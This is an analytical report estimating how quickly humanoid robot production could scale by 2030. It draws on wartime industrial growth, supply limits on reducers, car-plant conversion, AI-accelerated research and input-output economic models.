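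A shock also might not multiply growth that is already fast. Most of the industries in the table were growing slowly before their shocks, so they had a lot of room to speed up. The top of the humanoid range requires production to grow 5.5-fold a year for three years, faster than in any of the six cases. A more cautious method applies each industry's growth after its shock directly to the 200,000 humanoids. Humanoid production would then reach 1.4 million a year by the end of 2030 if it grew as fast as Soviet tank production did, 4.4 million if it matched American fighters, and 18 million if it matched American tanks.

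Official American figures suggest that fighter production grew slightly more slowly than the table shows. According to *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of wartime statistics, the armed forces accepted 1,689 fighters from factories in 1940, 4,421 in 1941, 10,780 in 1942, 24,005 in 1943 and 38,895 in 1944. Output grew 2.6-fold in 1941 but only 1.6-fold in 1944. From 1940 to 1943 it grew an average of 2.4-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the table, perhaps because Denain and Rivière measured from an earlier year. Using 2.4 would lower the ratio for fighters from 2.2 to 1.9, and the top of the humanoid range from 34 million to about 23 million.

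One case in the same statistics did grow as fast as the top of the range. American factories delivered 61 heavy bombers in 1940 and 9,524 in 1943, an increase of about 5.4-fold a year. Although a heavy bomber is a much more complicated machine than a humanoid, increasing production 156-fold is far easier from 61 units than from 200,000, because the first few thousand units can draw on parts and workers from much larger industries.

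### Is war a good guide?

Denain and Rivière are unsure whether their historical cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. There are good arguments on both sides.

Unlike robot companies, governments at war can order a factory to change products, ration materials and guarantee that they will buy the output. By the end of the Second World War, the American government owned roughly 90% of the country's capacity to make aircraft. The aircraft industry also had a head start, because Britain and France had ordered thousands of American planes before the United States entered the war. Measuring growth only from American entry would therefore make the response to the surge in demand look faster than it was.

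Peacetime buyers also move more slowly than armies at war. In Asterisk, Timothy Lee points out that Waymo's driverless cars already work, but it will still take years for most taxis to become driverless, partly because Waymo has to build factories and win regulators' approval. An employer has to test a new kind of robot and make it safe, whereas an army at war will often accept a weapon with known faults.

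A robot boom would strain the economy much less than World War II did. At the height of the war, the United States devoted more than a third of its output to fighting it, so weapons factories competed for steel, machines and workers. Ten million humanoids at $22,000 each would cost $220 billion, or roughly 0.2% of the world's yearly output. Demand could also last longer. Fighter production slowed in 1944 partly because the armed forces already had more planes than they could use, and wartime production collapsed once the fighting ended. Employers who could replace a $30-an-hour worker at a fraction of the cost would keep ordering robots for years.

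Wartime growth rates probably overstate how fast production could grow in the first year or two after a surge in demand, when companies would still be negotiating contracts and building plants. They may underestimate growth over the following decade, but the early years matter more for a 2030 deadline.

### Why the physical limits give a lower number

Denain and Rivière also estimate production from how quickly companies could build factories and obtain parts. They call a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible. A rate above 15 million would require things to go unusually well, especially the supply of reducers, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands.

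The two estimates differ mainly because production would take time to speed up. After a shock at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building plants, and parts shortages would ease only after the first year or so. That leaves about two years of fast growth, while the historical calculation includes three. If production followed the old trend through 2028 and then sped up as it did in the historical cases, it would reach 6 to 16 million a year, which removes most of the difference between the two estimates.

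Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan shows how long the delay can be, even in wartime. The American government asked Ford to build 1,200 B-24 bombers in December 1940, and construction of the plant began the following April, according to *A Historical Perspective* (Weber, 2001). By April 1944, workers were completing a bomber every 63 minutes, according to *Ford Motor Company Manual Containing Material Control Flow Chart*, a page from The Henry Ford, a Michigan museum. Ford took 40 months to get from the request to that rate, even with its experience making cars and the government's money. Chinese companies can now build factories much faster, and a humanoid is simpler than a bomber, which Ford had to split into 11 major assemblies and 69 smaller ones. On Ford's schedule, though, a humanoid plant requested in December 2027 would not reach the same stage until April 2031.

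Both ranges are based on the supply of reducers. The lower range matches what suppliers' current expansion plans would allow by 2030. The higher range assumes that reducer supply grows 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids. If most makers copied Tesla's complicated hands and tripled the number of reducers in each robot, the higher range would fall to between 1.7 and 5 million.

The lower range, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, seems "clearly achievable." If production grew at its old pace in 2028, it would reach about 500,000 a year. It would then need to grow 1.7- to 2.4-fold a year to reach the lower range, which is slower than the old trend. Reaching 5 to 10 million would take growth of 3.1- to 4.5-fold a year for two years. That is possible, since American production of tanks and synthetic rubber grew about as fast as the top of that range, but reaching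 10 million a year would mean matching some of the fastest industrial expansions on record.

On the path just described, factories would build a total of about 2 to 3 million humanoids between 2028 and 2030 if they reached the lower range, and about 4 to 7 million if they reached the higher one. Either total would be "noticeable". Even if they reached 34 million a year, the top of the historical estimate, they would build only about 20 million over the same period, a fifth of the "transformative" level.

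### If the surge came later

If the shock comes a year later, there is one less year of fast growth. The table shows the production rate at the end of 2030 for three possible shock dates. The rates are based on the assumption that output doubles every nine months until growth speeds up, and on the historical ratios of 1.4 to 2.2 after that. The last column allows a year for companies to build the first new factories.

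| Date of the shock | If growth speeds up at once | If growth speeds up a year later |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 9 to 34 million a year | 6 to 16 million a year |
| End of 2028 | 6 to 16 million a year | 4.5 to 7 million a year |
| End of 2029 | 4.5 to 7 million a year | 3.2 million a year |

If production takes a year to respond, a surge in demand at the end of 2029 would add no humanoids by the end of 2030, so the 3.2 million is what the earlier trend would have produced. Some companies could respond faster by adding shifts at existing plants, but most of the extra production would come after 2030.

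The table probably overestimates production if the shock comes late. It assumes that production keeps doubling every nine months while robots still can't do most manual work, but theme parks and laboratories will need only a limited number. If output instead doubled each year after 2027, it would reach 1.6 million a year by the end of 2030 without a shock.

Companies might also build factories before the robots are ready. Tesla is already preparing a line for a million humanoids a year while its engineers work on the hands. If that line could run at full speed when demand surged, the starting rate would be 1.2 million a year instead of 200,000, and the first year's delay would matter much less. Gradual improvement in robots could also lead companies to add factories early, because each step would justify some new capacity. If a sudden breakthrough surprised investors, it would create more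 excitement, but fewer factories would be ready.

### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

Todd suggests a much larger number, roughly a billion humanoids a year, if car factories were converted to build them. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. If each weighs 1,500 kilograms, together they weigh 135 billion kilograms, as much as 1.7 billion humanoids at about 80 kilograms each. Todd assumes that converting the factories would lose half of this capacity. He thinks the industry might reach a billion a year in less than five years.

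When Todd posted the estimate on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that people would still want cars, and would want them more if factories made fewer. Todd replied that converting half the factories would still yield 500 million robots a year, a small change for an estimate meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. Others argued that a humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, so it needs more machine time. Todd accepted that this might halve the output, but noted that lighter parts are easier to handle.

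Estimates based on factory space are lower than those based on weight. Todd's weight-based method implies that a plant could make about nine humanoids in place of each car, but Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid and car factories make about the same number of units per square foot. On that basis, converting every car plant in the world would give about 80 million humanoids a year, and converting half would give 40 million. Their estimate of units per square foot is uncertain, but the difference is more than tenfold, which matters even for a rough estimate.

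Suppliers are an even bigger problem. In a comment on Todd's original essay, a reader argued that the assembly plant is rarely what limits production. Car plants depend on whole regions of companies that make seats, pumps and motors. The figures for reducers support this. Building a billion humanoids a year, with 22 reducers each, would take 22 billion reducers, about 1,300 times what the world makes now. Converting car plants wouldn't provide them, although some gearbox factories could probably switch to making simpler types of reducer.

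The same reader thought that getting from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years, because precise machines with many joints need slow calibration and workers still build them by hand. This estimate is less convincing, since the reader compared humanoids with surgical robots and chip-making equipment and assumed 240 separate movements per robot, far more than even Optimus has. Chinese companies also already ship tens of thousands of humanoids a year.

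Other commenters thought car makers were well suited to building humanoids. Cars and humanoids both need batteries, motors, sensors and electronics, and neither needs a clean room. Humanoids also don't need the giant presses that stamp or cast car bodies. But a car factory may not be able to reuse its tools, even if the two products share components. When Ford began making Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines during World War II, its existing tools covered only about a tenth of what the work required.

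Two further objections, about lithium and maintenance, are weaker. Todd mentions a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production. But with 2-kilowatt-hour batteries, they would need 2 billion kilowatt-hours, about as much as the world's battery factories make now. Battery makers would have to double their output, which is hard but much easier than a tenfold increase. Another commenter argued that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and need 22 times the usual maintenance, so a robot's upkeep might cost 220% of its price instead of Todd's 33% a year. Even if it cost that much every year, maintaining a $10,000 robot would cost only about $3 an hour. The robots would need many technicians, but employers would still want to buy them.

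Todd's estimate also implies production well below a billion a year in 2030. If the five years began at the end of 2027, production would reach a billion a year at the end of 2032. Steady growth from 200,000 a year would require production to increase 5.5-fold each year. It would be about 33 million a year at the end of 2030, almost exactly the top of Denain and Rivière's historical range. In the forum discussion, Todd conceded that the original path, a tenfold increase every year for five years, was faster than American industry had managed in the war.

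He also gives a much slower case, in which production grows by about 30% a year. Many large companies have kept up that rate, and he treats it as a lower bound. At that pace, the world would be making only about 440,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2030.

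## Could AI-assisted research, or robots building robots, shorten the lead times?

The production estimates so far are based on ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers running the expansion. Advanced AI could speed up the design of robots and their software, direct human workers and firms, or operate robots that build more robots. Faster software research probably matters most for 2030, because it could make robots worth mass-producing sooner. Robots that build robots would arrive later, and at first they would mainly replace workers, whom robot factories can already hire.

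| Route | Steps it could shorten | Steps it would barely change |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up design and software | Designing parts, planning the plant, writing control software, tracing faults | Construction, deliveries, wear tests |
| AI directs workers and firms | Construction, scheduling of deliveries, the ramp to full output | Wear tests, the top speed of existing machines |
| Robots build robots and factories | Work on building sites and production lines, especially at night | Wear tests, permits, waits for scarce parts |

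### Why a tenfold speed-up saves only nine months

Suppose a company needs 24 months to get a new robot and its factory ready for large-scale sales. Design, planning and fault-finding take 10 months, and construction, deliveries and durability tests take the other 14. If AI does the first group of tasks ten times as fast, they take one month and the total falls to 15 months, which makes the whole process only 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the company would still need 14 months for the rest.

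More generally, if AI works s times as fast on tasks that used to take D months, and everything else takes R months, the new lead time is:

D/s + R

How much of the lead time AI can speed up matters more than exactly how fast the AI is. If AI could do 16 of the 24 months of work ten times faster, the lead time would fall to 9.6 months. If it could speed up only four months of the work by that much, the lead time would still be more than 20 months.

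The example may overstate how much AI can speed up fault-finding, because AI can't diagnose a fault that hasn't appeared yet. If two of the ten months are spent waiting for the line to produce enough robots for faults to appear, AI speeds up only the other eight. The lead time then falls to 16.8 months, a speedup of 1.4 times.

To cut the lead time much further, the company has to shorten the other 14 months. The next table divides them into seven months of construction, four of deliveries and three of durability tests. The first three columns of figures follow from the example and from the gap of about a third between usual and best building times in China. The last column is based on a guess that robots working day and night would halve the remaining construction time.

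| Step (months) | Today | AI speeds up design | Better-run sites and suppliers as well | Robots on site day and night as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, planning and fault-finding | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Construction | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Deliveries | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Durability tests | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 15 | 12 | 9.5 |

With all three kinds of help, the company finishes about two and a half times as fast. Deliveries and durability tests then take up nearly two-thirds of the shortened schedule. AI might shorten the wait for deliveries by redesigning a joint around a reducer that is already in stock. It could also help engineers choose better accelerated wear tests, but the gearbox still has to turn for thousands of hours.

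These figures are also based on each step starting only when the last one ends. In practice, companies order machines while they are still designing the product. If design overlaps with construction, finishing the design sooner might not bring the opening date forward.

### What AI has sped up so far

The best measurement of AI speeding up research comes from METR, an independent research organisation that spent 11 weeks investigating AI development at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

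Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If both numbers are right, it is as if AI had sped up about half of the company's research 12-fold and left the rest unchanged. The comparison is rough, because the larger number comes from informal polls and interviews and the smaller one from benchmark scores. But the worked example would lead us to expect a large gain for individuals and a much smaller one for the whole company.

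This acceleration seems to be recent. In July 2026, Anthropic judged in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the company's threshold for a "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. By September the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings. The commentary quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying the threshold now appears to have been crossed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic also redacted much of the report, including the analysis of what might slow further progress, so outsiders can't fully check it.

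OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar evidence about the company's own work. The company reports having an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents are good at troubleshooting research software, and one internal team stopped holding help sessions because so few researchers came. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

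All of this concerns research done on computers. There is much less evidence that AI shortens hardware design or the start-up of factories. Ujjwal Kumar's claim that engineers can find many of a workstation's faults in simulation is plausible, but he works for a robot maker and gave no measurement of how many months this saves. Multiplier's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* finds a growing body of good technical research on robots, but almost no work on what that research implies about how quickly AI could transform the physical world.

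Some researchers have begun to let AI run physical experiments. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, Nvidia software that puts robots through the same cycle of autonomous experiments that AI agents already use for software. This could save researchers a lot of time because they don't have to plan and supervise each trial. But the trials still run at physical speed, so a more capable AI can speed up the research only by choosing better trials or using more robots. If each trial takes a minute, for example, 100 robots working day and night can complete 144,000 trials a day.

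### Forethought's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) makes the most detailed argument that AI could transform physical production, though they call it a rough research note. It describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace those workers and build more robots and factories. Finally, tiny machines assemble products at the scale of atoms. This last stage is too speculative to affect an estimate for 2030.

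AI could start directing people before robots work well, because people can already do the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers wearing phones or other sensors so that AI can watch what they do and advise them in real time. The same data would help AI improve how whole factories run and coordinate large projects, including building new plants.

They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, from three gains that multiply together:

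| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | Office workers move to manual jobs after AI takes over their work |

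The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to about 10. Its summary says the gain could come "within a few years".

Much of the tenfold gain probably wouldn't arrive by 2030. Office workers won't move into factories in such numbers unless AI has already replaced them, so the third gain comes late, and without it the increase is sixfold at most. Top firms owe some of their advantage to better machines and more valuable products, which a manager can't get from good advice alone. Workers may also object to constant monitoring. The estimates come from comparing existing workers and firms. A trial in which AI directed a real factory would be much stronger evidence.

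But even a small part of this gain could matter, because it would increase the output of existing plants. If reducer makers got 50% more from their machines, the ceiling on humanoid production would rise from about 500,000 a year to 750,000 without new buildings. Of the three routes, only directing workers could avoid much of the lead time.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the physical expansion to begin after AI has automated much of software research, and to run more slowly. Physical work is more varied than AI research, and recordings of how people do it are scarcer. Robot technology also improves more slowly. They say AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, but they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as the model is trained,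 but building millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design.

The loop could start late and still be strong. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. They would disagree with a sceptic about 2030 mainly over when the loop starts.

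### How fast could robots double their own number?

The world's stock of robots last doubled in about six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly it could double once robots did all the work.

They first estimate how long today's factories would take to produce new equipment worth as much as their own. American manufacturing produced $2.60 of value in 2022 for every $5.40 of physical capital it used. If all that value went into more capital, the stock would double in about two years. They think highly capable AI managers could cut this time by a factor of two to four, and settle on an estimate of roughly a year or less.

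The other method estimates how long a humanoid would take to earn the cost of building another one. It assumes a $100,000 robot that works day and night and does as much as six average workers who each earn $40,000 a year. Such a robot would produce $240,000 of value a year and pay for itself in five months. Doubling the number of robots that quickly would require new factories within weeks, at enormous cost, so the adjusted estimate is that doubling would take one or two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI might then halve that time.

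Both methods point to a doubling time of about a year. The paper's main text puts it "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". The second method also depends on a robot far better than anything available now. UBTech estimates that its robots work at half of human pace at best, which is a quarter of the pace that Davidson and Hadshar assume.

Yearly doubling would be slower than the recent growth of humanoid shipments, which doubled about every six to eight months in 2026. Over 33 months, doubling every year produces 6.7-fold growth, compared with nearly 13-fold for doubling every nine months. Humanoid makers can grow quickly today because they are tiny and buy their machines, steel and electricity from an enormous economy. In Forethought's scenario, the whole industrial base would double in a year, so robot production could keep growing long after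 it would otherwise have run out of parts.

For the same reason, using robots to assemble robots wouldn't transform output by 2030. Estimates of the labour needed to assemble a humanoid range from about 7 to 140 hours. A humanoid that runs for 5,000 hours a year at half of human pace does 2,500 hours of human work, enough to assemble between 18 and 360 new robots. If assembly labour were the only limit, the number of robots could multiply many times over every year. But each new robot also needs motors, reducers, sensors and factory space, which assembly robots don't supply.

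Companies can hire people for the assembly work anyway. Even the highest estimate, 786,000 workers to build ten million robots a year, is about one in 4,600 of the people now employed worldwide. Robots would help most on night shifts and in jobs where skilled people are scarce, such as building factories in Western countries.

Denain and Rivière leave robots building robots out of their production estimates because they expect it to matter only after companies have deployed many capable robots. They think it would shorten their timelines, at least after the first few waves of production. The number of robots needed for assembly alone isn't impossibly large. Working at half the human pace, 28,000 to 560,000 humanoids could do all the assembly work for ten million robots a year. Replacing the people who mine the ore, make the steel and build the machine tools would take many more.

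### Binder's input-output estimate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has made a more careful estimate. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) concludes that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its output roughly every year.

His method is input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other industry. A table might show how much electricity and ore go into a dollar of aluminium. Other tables show how much machinery and how many buildings each industry needs, and how fast they wear out. In 1945, Leontief used such tables to project American steel needs for 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

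A made-up economy with a single industry shows how the growth rate follows from the data. Suppose $100 of robots and factories makes $70 of new robots and factories a year, after paying for materials and energy, and $10 of that replaces what has worn out. The remaining $60 adds 60% to the stock. The doubling time for a continuous growth rate g is:

ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g

At a rate of 0.6 a year, the economy doubles in about 14 months.

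Binder does this for about 400 industries at once, looking for the mix that can grow fastest together, with each industry supplying what the others need. Because no industry can grow far beyond what its suppliers can support, those that take longest to produce their own value limit how fast the whole mix can grow. With current technology, energy is the tightest limit, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from Binder's longer series.

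He adds the cost of replacing people with robots and computers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), he prices a robot body at $30,000. If it earned $30 an hour, day and night, it would pay for itself in six weeks. With the maintenance, computing and supervision costs used earlier, a robot at the same price that worked two shifts at half of human pace would take about eight months to do so.

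Robots would be a small part of such an economy's capital, so their cost has a limited effect on the result. With equipment used as intensively as it is now, Binder finds a doubling time of about 15 months at his central costs, and just over two years if robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing.

The doubling time also depends on how hard the factories run. Binder estimates that, with costlier mining, a one-month delay for equipment and a six-month delay for buildings, the economy would double in 1.2 years if plants ran at the rate they could manage in an emergency, and in nine months if they never stopped. Those figures assume that owners reinvest everything. If they reinvested only half, doubling would take about 20 months. Results for other industrial countries are similar.

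Binder's estimate makes three large assumptions: that AI can do all the work humans do at a competitive cost, that robots under its control can do the physical part, and that the economy already has the right mix of industries. But it also assumes no new production technology, which makes it cautious if AI improves manufacturing methods.

The existing economy has far too many shops and offices, and too few machine-tool makers, to grow at that rate. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the transition and finds that energy output couldn't double in the first two years after full automation, even if all spare output went into growth. Doubling would more realistically take about four years once he includes construction delays. Repurposing existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, because people still need most of what these produce, and much of the remaining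 stock is housing.

The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder notes that this is broadly comparable to Denain and Rivière's estimates, although the two methods have almost nothing in common. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave "very little" information about its likelihood. That seems fair, because input-output tables can show how fast a fully automated economy could grow, but not when AI will be able to run one.

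### Know-how and experiments

Skilled factory workers know many things that nobody has written down, such as how a cutting tool sounds just before it fails. An AI that has read every manual still lacks this knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses the related view that progress in ordinary technologies depends on lessons people can learn only by using them. Tesla's trouble with robot hands fits this view, because its engineers learn which fingers wear out by running them.

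Sensors on workers would capture some of this knowledge, as Forethought suggests, but a company has to install them and collect the data before the AI can learn from it. AI might also learn more than people do from the same experience. If it learned ten times as much from each robot built, the effect would equal 3.3 extra doublings of production. On Todd's learning curve, where each doubling cuts costs by 20%, that would bring a $100,000 robot down to about $48,000. At one doubling every nine months, the industry would otherwise need two and a half years to reach that cost. The tenfold figure is hypothetical, and the AI would still need some robots to learn from.

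Experiments are harder to run with robots than with software. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that reinforcement learning is much more expensive with robots than with text, and that mistakes do much more harm. An error by a driverless car can kill someone, while a language model that gets a sum wrong wastes only a little computing. Google once tried to collect data from an "arm farm", where robot arms practised around the clock, but closed it.

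Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, and Denain and Rivière note that better software has often made up for limited hardware. AI-assisted research could therefore help a lot with robots whose bodies are already good enough, but it will help less with developing a new hand or gearbox.

### Suppliers, chips and regulation

Binder's one-month delay for equipment is an average, and he acknowledges that specialised machines can take more than a year to arrive. A robot maker that needs a particular gear-grinding machine still has to wait for it, even if most other equipment comes quickly. Binder argues that an economy can compensate for long waits by expanding the slow industries more than the others. That works over a decade, when there is time to build more machine-tool factories, but it does little for a company trying to open a plant in 2029.

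Chips might be a more serious obstacle. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year could be tricky with current technology, and wasn't sure that much higher spending would make up for the long lead times. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the capital the economy needs, but admitted that he hadn't examined them in detail and that his broad industry categories might hide the problem. The commenter still expected a fairly fast expansion. For humanoids in 2030, the memory shortage is probably the more immediate concern.

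Regulation could delay the use of robots more than their production. Binder argues that no single government can stop an automated economy, because the factories would move somewhere more permissive and the profits would be enormous. The argument is convincing for production, since Chinese companies already make nearly all humanoids. But a warehouse in Germany has to satisfy European safety law wherever its robots come from.

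Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could help with the last. This assumes that people can learn the remaining task quickly, so it would not hold for a while if that task were diagnosing problems on a new production line, which few people can do.

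Binder argues that delays in general matter little because nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and a few years of slow adoption are "a rounding error" next to that uncertainty. He is right for his purposes, but those few years decide whether robots will be in wide use by the end of 2030.

### How much building would fit before the end of 2030?

The most useful public date for planning is March 2028, when OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. The system would work under human supervision on AI models and on making them safe, not on designing gearboxes or opening factories. The date could slip. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after a security incident, and says it will slow or stop development again if it can't make its systems safe enough.

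Better AI research could still bring forward the date when robots can do most manual work. Suppose that, at the old pace of progress, this would have happened at the end of 2029. If the whole effort went 1.9 times as fast from the end of 2026, it would happen around July 2028. If half the effort were physical data collection and testing that AI didn't speed up, it would happen around April 2029. These dates are only illustrative, but a gain of eight to seventeen months matches the time it takes to build a factory in China.

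The next table shows what companies could build if they started work on the day robots became good enough. It uses Denain and Rivière's construction times and Musk's minimum of one year to ramp up production.

| Robots good enough by the end of | Months left | New plant in China, at best | Converted American car plant | New plant in most Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 33 | Full output by September to December 2029 | Full output by September 2029 to January 2030 | Opens in March 2030 or later, still ramping up at the end of the year |
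| March 2029 | 21 | Full output by September to December 2030 | Full output by September 2030 to January 2031 | Opens in March 2031 or later |
| March 2030 | 9 | Opens between September and December 2030 | Opens between September 2030 and January 2031 | Opens in March 2032 or later |

Robots would be good enough by March 2028 only if they matched OpenAI's software schedule, which is unlikely because they need so much physical testing. Even then, a Chinese company would have time to bring only one new plant to full output by the end of 2030. It could apply what it learned to a second plant, which would open between March and September 2030 but not reach full output that year.

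In the middle case, cutting the lead time by less than 40% could roughly double the number of robots delivered by the end of 2030. A plant designed for a million robots a year, started in China at the end of March 2029, would make about 330,000 to 580,000 by then. If AI made both construction and the ramp 1.6 times as fast, as in the worked example, the same plant would make about 860,000 to a million. Ten such plants could add nine or ten million robots, but at full output they would need about 220 million reducers a year, 13 times what the world makes now.

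If robots became good enough only in March 2030, new plants wouldn't make much difference unless AI cut the combined time for construction and production ramp-up to well under a year. Plants that companies had started earlier, expecting the software to improve, would matter far more.

Full automation in March 2028 would be much more extreme than OpenAI's target, but it gives a useful high-end case. On Binder's timetable, the number of robots would pass 20 million around March 2032. If the number doubled every year until then, it would be about 8 million at the end of 2030, which is well within the "noticeable" level. The number would probably be lower, because growth from almost nothing is faster than yearly doubling at first. If yearly doubling continued after March 2032, the total would reach 100 million, the "transformative" level, around the middle of 2034.

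Companies can begin some of the slow work before AI is ready, as Tesla is doing at Fremont. They can expand reducer production, secure sites and power connections, and run wear tests on joints that several robot designs could share. If they finish some of this work in 2027, AI researchers and robot builders will have less to speed up in 2029.

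## Could other machines spread widely even if humanoids do not?

Other robots already far outnumber humanoids. Makers of robot vacuums, drones and factory arms have factories, suppliers and customers in place, so they avoid many of the delays that humanoid makers face. But most of these machines use little AI. Driverless taxis, which use a lot of it, have spread slowly for reasons mostly unrelated to manufacturing.

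### Quadrupeds, wheeled robots and drones

Denain and Rivière estimate how many of each kind of robot manufacturers made in 2025 and how long output took to double. The last column extends those trends to 2030.

| Machine | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Yearly output in 2030 on the same trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 5.2 million |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | about 8 years | 870,000 |
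| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | 33 million | 3.5 years | 89 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 56 million |

The 2030 figures for wheeled robots and drones are probably too high, because their growth has been slowing slightly.

Physical AI would already be in wide use if every robot counted. A stricter test is whether a machine decides what to do by itself in a place nobody has prepared for it. Most factory arms fail this test because they repeat movements an engineer programmed. Most drones rely on a pilot, although many can hold their position or avoid a tree without help. A robot vacuum passes, but its mistakes, such as missing a corner or bumping a chair, do no harm.

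Quadrupeds come closer to what people mean by physical AI. They keep their balance on rough ground while they inspect or guard a site. Chinese makers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600. If output kept doubling every 10 months, factories would make about 9 million quadrupeds between 2026 and 2030. But most have no arm, so they can photograph a leaking valve but not close it. Most drones have the same limitation, so both could become common while people still do nearly all manual work.

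Manufacturers could also expand production of these machines faster than that of humanoids. In Denain and Rivière's central estimate, factories would be making 8 to 15 million quadrupeds a year by the end of 2030 if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could make 100 to 200 million drones a year, because drones don't need purpose-built factories and propellers are much easier to make than reducers.

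### Factory arms and warehouse robots

The newest figures for industrial robots are slightly higher than Denain and Rivière's. The International Federation of Robotics reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before. China installed 354,000, up 20%. That leaves about 246,000 for the rest of the world, almost exactly as many as in 2024. Installations fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany but rose by 12% in the United States.

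The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7% a year. If that growth continued through 2030 and retirements rose only slowly, factories would have between 7 and 8 million industrial robots at the end of that year, up from 5 million now. The federation says AI is making robots more capable and easier to program, but it doesn't forecast a sudden jump in installations. A trade association has little reason to underestimate its own market, so the forecast is fairly good evidence that factory owners aren't planning a jump either.

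Amazon's million warehouse robots show how far a simple machine can spread. Most are low, wheeled vehicles that drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a person, who picks out the item. Amazon lays out the floor for the robots and largely keeps people out of their way, so the robots need little understanding of their surroundings. It also owns the buildings and decides how staff work in them, whereas a company that sells robots to a thousand different warehouses has to adapt to each one.

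### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, clearly pass the stricter test. They make their own decisions among pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, and mistakes can kill people. They are also the most complete example of a physical AI product going from prototype to paid service.

Waymo has gone furthest in the United States. It began in 2009 as a Google project and took more than ten years to offer a driverless ride in a city. Growth has been much faster since. Waymo had driven 100 million miles without a human driver by 2025, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. By early October 2026 the total was 270 million miles, and Waymo was giving over 500,000 paid rides a week with more than 4,000 cars in 15 American markets, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first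 month in Austin* (2026). Later that month it announced nearly 250 square miles of additional coverage in five areas within a week, as Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

The number of cities Waymo serves makes the service look more widespread than it is. Bloomberg estimated, as reported in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), that San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500. Those three areas had about two-thirds of Waymo's cars, while Houston had 50 and Denver a few dozen.

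The best ride data comes from California's regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, up 50% from a year earlier. If Bloomberg's estimates for San Francisco and Los Angeles are right, each car gave about 24 rides a day.

| Operator | Number of robotaxis | Date | What the count covers |
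|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | over 4,000 | early October 2026 | Cars in commercial service in the US |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | end of September 2026 | Whole fleet |
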